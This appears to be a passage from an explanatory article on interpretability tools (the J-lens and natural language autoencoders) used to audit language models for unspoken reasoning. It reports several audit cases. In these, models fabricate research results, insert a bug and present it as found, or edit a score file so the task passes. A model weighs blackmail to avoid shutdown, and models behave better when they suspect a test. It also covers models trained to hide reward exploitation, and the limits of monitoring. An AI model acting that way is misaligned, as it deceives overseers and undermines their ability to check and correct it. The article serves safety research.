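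The share of reasoning that a model writes out can also shrink in an ordinary transformer. Developers can train the model to do several previously written steps in one pass, making fuller use of its existing depth. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Either such training or greater depth could contribute to this difference, so its cause is difficult to determine. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible cause but not an established one.

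Models still seem to need to write out their reasoning on harder tasks. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. One would expect this if such tasks take more steps than fit into a single forward pass. A model that could feed its full hidden state back into its first layer would not have to write those steps down.

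## What can reading the stream tell someone checking a model, and what does it miss?

Before a company releases a model, its auditors look for signs of deception and other misbehaviour, mostly by reading what the model writes. They learn less this way if the model reasons more without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

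If a model's unspoken judgements pass through the J-space, auditors can look for them there. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so auditors could run it on many transcripts and read only the suspicious ones.

### Unspoken judgements in audits

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several cases from Anthropic's audits. In one, an AI auditor told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored these results and reported research progress that it had made up.

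The J-lens suggested that the model left out the search results because it took them for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model that reads it. The lens's top words inside the results included "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". A suspected prompt injection doesn't explain why the model invented other results. From this answer alone, the model might instead seem to be covering up bad news about its developer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is very impressed by this case, because a prompt injection wouldn't have been an obvious explanation on first reading.

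Two other cases come from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in a codebase, failed, and then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the text contained any word related to deception. In the other, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

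An auditor could have caught both actions without a lens by checking what the model changed. The readings are more useful for judging whether the model misunderstood the task or knew that its results were false. But these are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the lens would miss such knowledge.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". It never showed them in a version without this training, and the logit lens didn't show them.

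Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary programming requests, its J-space contained words like "secretly" and "fraud". Many of these words were already there after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect a topic from its recent training rather than a plan. Nanda raises a similar concern about narrowly trained models in general, since narrow training can make a model represent its topic all the time. Goals that arise in normal training could be harder to find.

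### When the model no longer suspects a test

In a well-known safety test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed representations related to being tested from the J-space. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its suspicion that it was being tested had therefore probably contributed to its good behaviour, and the original test had made it look safer than it was. It still declined in most runs, typically because it considered blackmail wrong.

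Nanda is more cautious about this result. Removing these representations may simply keep the model from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. The original runs provide some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. In 29% of them, or about 52, the model didn't mention a test, and none of these led to blackmail. If the blackmail rate were 7%, we would expect about four attempts, with only about a 2% chance of seeing none. But this calculation treats all runs as alike, and the 52 may have come mostly from versions of the prompt in which blackmail was unlikely anyway.

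### Training what the model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with representations of words it might say, then changing what it would say should also change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They let Haiku 4.5 start on 10,000 tasks and stopped it partway through each one.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
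3. They showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and had it write an answer based on the relevant ones.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to give that answer without them. They trained it only on the answer, not on the work that came before.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise its progress after an agent had failed to find a bug and fabricated one. In the other, it played a professional, such as a medical consultant, with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest):

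| Model | Fabricated bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, without ethics-related J-lens vectors | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After reflection training, without those vectors | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model answered. Removing their vectors undid most of the improvement on the fabricated bug and about half of the improvement on the deceptive roles. Some of the effect on the deceptive roles may be a general effect of the removal, since it also made the original model more deceptive.

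The bug test is fairly close to the training, because a request for a progress summary also interrupts the model and calls for an honest account. The role-plays are less similar, so the improvement there is better evidence that the training carries over. Nanda finds the method interesting but notes that it could have come from several theories of how language models work. Its success is therefore only weak evidence for the J-space.

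### Turning activations into text

The J-lens gives a list of words, while a natural language autoencoder describes a vector from the stream in a few short paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method, which uses two modified copies of the model. The first copy receives the vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second succeeds.

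The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always predicting the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training the copies on summaries written by Claude typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

This training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. If the code had depended on the exact wording, the reconstructions would probably have become much worse.

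False statements are a bigger problem. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general topic rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

The method still helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it had represented the user as a Russian speaker before the message contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone.

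Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator either the J-lens or the autoencoder and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts. On the Russian transcript, the J-lens scored 6.0 out of 10 and the autoencoder 9.9, partly because the J-lens readings at the early positions contained no words related to Russian. However, the comparison favours the autoencoder because the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used it.

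Autoencoders also need much more compute. Reinforcement learning for one on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and describing a single vector takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### How often the readings are wrong

Auditors would especially like to know when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used autoencoders to look for such suspicions in Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test tasks. On ten of the sets, they found suspicions in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They also found suspicions in two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests. But they could not check what the model believed in each case.

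Gurnee and colleagues built a similar detector from the J-lens. It measures how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear compared with 100 unrelated words. They tested it on about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, 198 of which the autoencoder method had flagged. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one in about 85% of random pairs.

This would still produce a lot of false alarms, because so few positions were flagged. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

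| Threshold | Flagged positions caught | Other positions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | About 150 | About 21,500 |
| Strict enough to catch only 1% of other positions | About 40 | About 940 |

Even with the strict threshold, only about 4% of alarms would match the autoencoder's. Some of the rest could be cases the autoencoder missed.

A better test needs prompts for which researchers know whether the model suspected it was being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to include § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign seems to work as intended. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model it was being tested raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94%.

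They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods was reliable, and they didn't consistently do better than guessing.

The J-lens results may depend on the kind of test. The model used the sign on almost all questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 0.2% of prompts in a set of staged workplace scenarios. Words like "fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged scenario better than an exam question, so a score based on them could miss many of the MMLU cases. Donnelly and colleagues also took their readings before the sign appeared, perhaps sometimes before the model had recognised the test. Still, their model relied on obvious clues, so subtler suspicions could be even harder to detect.

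A newer version of the lens, called J++, may reduce the noise. The original J-lens averages derivatives over many positions, some of which are very noisy. The J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), sorts the activations into groups, averages each group separately, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. It found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the original, but that is a different task from detecting suspicion.

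### What a list of words can't settle

Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, and expects it to produce many false positives and miss some important things. It may not help at all in a particular investigation, but Nanda says hardly any existing interpretability method is more dependable.

A word's absence from the J-lens readout is weak evidence that a model is behaving well. Since well-practised tasks can bypass the J-space, a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might bypass it too. The lens can also miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

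The words that do appear can be ambiguous. In the audits, "fake" seems to have referred to the search results in one case, to the model's own invented bug in another, and to the whole situation in the blackmail test. The auditor has to work out from the context what the word refers to, and can check an interpretation by changing a single detail of the prompt. When a user reported taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, the J-lens showed "safe". When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, it showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the same position, so the words were fairly clearly about the dose.

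Even a word with a clear meaning doesn't reveal how the model arrived at its answer. In another test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong result for a calculation, and the model reported the right one without mentioning the difference. The J-lens showed "hiding" and "secret". "Hiding" probably reflected instructions that described the tool's output as private, rather than a plan to deceive the user, since it appeared before the wrong result came back.

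Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same behaviour in a case where the right answer was 491 and the tool returned 492. They traced which features led to the answer and found that the model had already calculated 491 while reading the question. It then attended more strongly to that result than to the tool's.
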